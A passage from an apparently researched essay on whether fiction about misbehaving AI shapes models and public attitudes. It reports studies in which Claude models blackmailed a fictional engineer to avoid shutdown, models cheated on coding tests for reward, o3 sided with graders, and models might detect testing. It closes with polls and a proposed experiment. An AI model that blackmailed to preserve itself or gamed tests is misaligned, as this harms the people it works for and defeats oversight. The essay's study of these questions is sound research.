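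On the original quiz, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together than those of the small models, and all three behaved much better. In conversations, the two versions trained on the documents did at least as well as the third. The version trained on the good documents did better on a blackmail test, the one trained on the bad documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being, and the two did about equally well on the other tests. When the models worked as agents, for example on coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

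OpenAI has no firm explanation. Documents about alignment failures, good or bad, might make the subject more prominent in the model and so make later training more effective. They might also help the model recognise when it is being tested, in which case its better scores would be weak evidence of better behaviour.

Size alone may not explain why the effect faded. Geodesic Research, the group behind the original experiment, later trained Nemotron, a 120-billion-parameter model, on documents about AIs that misbehave only in a special mode. Young reports that the model learned to confine its misalignment to that mode. OpenAI's version went through much more training after the documents, which could have weakened their effect.

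Anthropic reached a more favourable conclusion in May. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why older Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test. In the test, the model handles a company's email and learns that the engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, hadn't prepared the model for such situations, so it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories.

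They then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of which dealt with blackmail, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In separate runs, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. A different method, which needed less text, trained Claude to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Claude's average rate of misconduct on three tests then fell from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent.

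Anthropic publicly blamed the model's blackmail on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, an essay named after the idea that writing about something can bring it into being, disputes this. Its author suggests in the comments that the model might have copied human blackmailers, since an affair in a story is usually there for somebody to exploit, or that reinforcement learning might have given it a weak drive for power. Enough good stories could have overwhelmed either cause. One reader fairly replied that the experiment still shows that pretraining matters. But Kutasov and colleagues didn't report adding or removing any stories about hostile AI, so their experiment shows that good text helps without establishing that bad text caused the blackmail.

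A model can also profess a belief without acting on it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) examined models that learned to cheat for reward and then became misaligned in other ways. Instructions that presented the cheating as acceptable stopped the misalignment from spreading. The researchers then tried to instil the same belief through documents. The model defended the belief even under hostile questioning and in debate, but the belief did not stop the misalignment from spreading the way the instructions had. So a model that absorbed the belief that AI is doomed to turn on people wouldn't necessarily act on it.

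### Whether a superintelligence would need the stories

*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* also argues that a superintelligence could think of hostile strategies without learning them from human writers. A model that is good at coding can see that editing a test is an easy way to pass it, and a more intelligent model could see that power is useful for almost any goal. Deleting every story about evil AI would not prevent this reasoning, and history books would still describe the Spanish conquest of the Americas.

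Højmark and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 tends to side with the grader. This supports the same conclusion, since the tendency grew during reinforcement learning, which doesn't involve stories about AI. The AI Futures Project adds that Claude seems to care about animals, as its maker does, although most people who write on the internet care less. This suggests that post-training shapes a model's values more than the large volume of internet text does.

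The group could answer remaining worries by arguing that if gloomy stories could make an AI dangerous, cheerful ones could make it safe, and a company could produce a million of them. Tice and colleagues generated about 7.5 million documents about well-behaved AIs and got good results in their small models. OpenAI used far fewer and got little benefit, so this remedy may be harder to carry out than the argument suggests.

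Stories probably matter most while models still fill the gaps in their training by imitation. For a system that can work out its own strategies, the goals it acquired in training matter much more. In either case, the companies choose what their models learn from. They can filter out essays about doom without asking anyone to stop writing them, and people may need the warning.

### What warnings do to readers

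Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI companies and governments should avoid "doomerism", which he called "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* takes this remark to be about training text, but it applies at least as well to human readers, who can become discouraged.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems AI is already causing. The experiments involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants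 in every group worried more about those immediate harms than about extinction.

The experiments are large and well designed, so the distraction argument looks weak, at least for a brief exposure. In the University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said only that long-term worries don't *automatically* displace present ones. Participants read just a few headlines, so the results don't show what years of alarming news would do. Hoes and Gilardi also measured concern rather than behavior, and a worried person may campaign, look for a job at an AI company, or do nothing.

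Morris (2026), in *VET*, a framework for sorting claims about AI, still thinks that stories of doom might crowd out more pressing criticism, turn people against safe and useful applications in medicine and science, or inspire violence. Early in 2026 a man attacked Sam Altman's home and tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. Morris offers no experiment, and one attacker is weak evidence about ordinary readers. But averages can't rule out rare reactions. Even if researchers had followed all 10,800 participants for years and seen no violence, the true rate could be as high as one in 3,600.

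Campaigners have a more practical complaint: warnings of extinction don't prompt people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) say this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and can't connect extinction by AI to anything in their own lives. They report that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health instead, and that tests of messages support this. The researchers work for organisations that want the public to engage with AI policy, which gives them a stake in finding messages that work, but also good reason to get the answer right.

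These findings are compatible, because people can become more afraid of extinction after reading a headline about it while still being more concerned about their jobs. But a message about jobs fits the elite-gain view at least as well as the no-winner view, because a worker can easily imagine her employer getting rich by dismissing her. The claim that even the employer will lose might seem as remote to her as extinction does, though it would concern the employer personally.

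The best evidence on whether pessimism makes people act comes from research on climate change. Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues tested 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries (*Science Advances*, 2024). One message presented scientific facts in a deliberately gloomy style. It raised people's willingness to share information about the climate by about 12 per cent, more than any other message did. The researchers also offered participants a dull task that would pay for real trees. None of the 11 messages made people do more of it, and several made them do less.

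So gloomy messages may be better at getting people to talk than at getting them to work. The comparison with AI is loose, since most people had heard about climate change for decades, and the gloomy message described grim consequences without calling them inevitable. Because the experiment didn't vary belief in inevitability, it can't show whether pessimism makes people give up.

### How common pessimism is

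Americans are uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64 per cent of adults said that AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both main parties, and 8 per cent said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared that poll with four other surveys and found more negative than positive views in all five.

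These figures don't measure fatalism. Someone who says AI is moving too fast may well think it could go more slowly, and someone who puts the risk of dying at 2 per cent could reasonably call herself very concerned about survival.

In a 2024 survey, the Pew Research Center came closer to asking who will benefit. It found that 24 per cent of American adults expected AI to benefit them personally and 43 per cent expected it to harm them. Among AI experts, 76 per cent expected to benefit. But someone who expects to be harmed could believe either that an elite will gain or that no one will. A pollster would also have to ask how the owners of AI companies will fare to distinguish these views.

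### What a test of the no-winner view would need

None of these experiments tests what happens when people come to believe that even the elite won't gain. Hoes and Gilardi came closest with their headlines about catastrophe, since extinction would kill the rich too, but they didn't compare these with headlines about a future in which the rich survive and prosper.

A proper test would vary who wins separately from whether anyone can change the outcome. Participants could each read one of four short articles. In two, a few owners end up with everything, and in the other two the owners lose as well. Within each pair, one article would say that governments can still prevent this and the other that they can't. The articles would have to be equally long, vivid and frightening, or the researchers might measure fear instead. A fifth group would read about an unrelated topic.

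The experimenters would then have to measure what people do. They could offer participants money to keep or give to a campaign, or invite them to write to a legislator. Participants could also play the pacing game for real stakes, to test whether belief in a shared loss makes people more willing to pace and whether fatalism cancels the effect. A second round a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

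Such a study would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in support for regulation from 50 to 55 per cent. It would be more interesting to test whether hope of prevention has a larger effect on people who expect everyone to lose. Detecting a five-point difference in that effect would require about 3,100 people in each of the four groups, or more than 12,000 altogether.

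The public doesn't decide how fast to train the next model, so researchers would learn more about the elite by surveying investors, officials and engineers at AI companies, though few of them have time for surveys and their answers might be guarded. Researchers would learn more from where engineers choose to work than from their answers.

The same comparison could be run more cheaply on AI models. Tice and colleagues have published their models and data, and training one of their models from scratch cost about $35,000. Stories in which a few owners win usually feature an AI that serves them faithfully, while many stories in which nobody wins feature an AI that pushes the owners aside. A model that imitated the faithful AI might help a would-be dictator, and one that imitated the disloyal AI might disobey everyone, including him.
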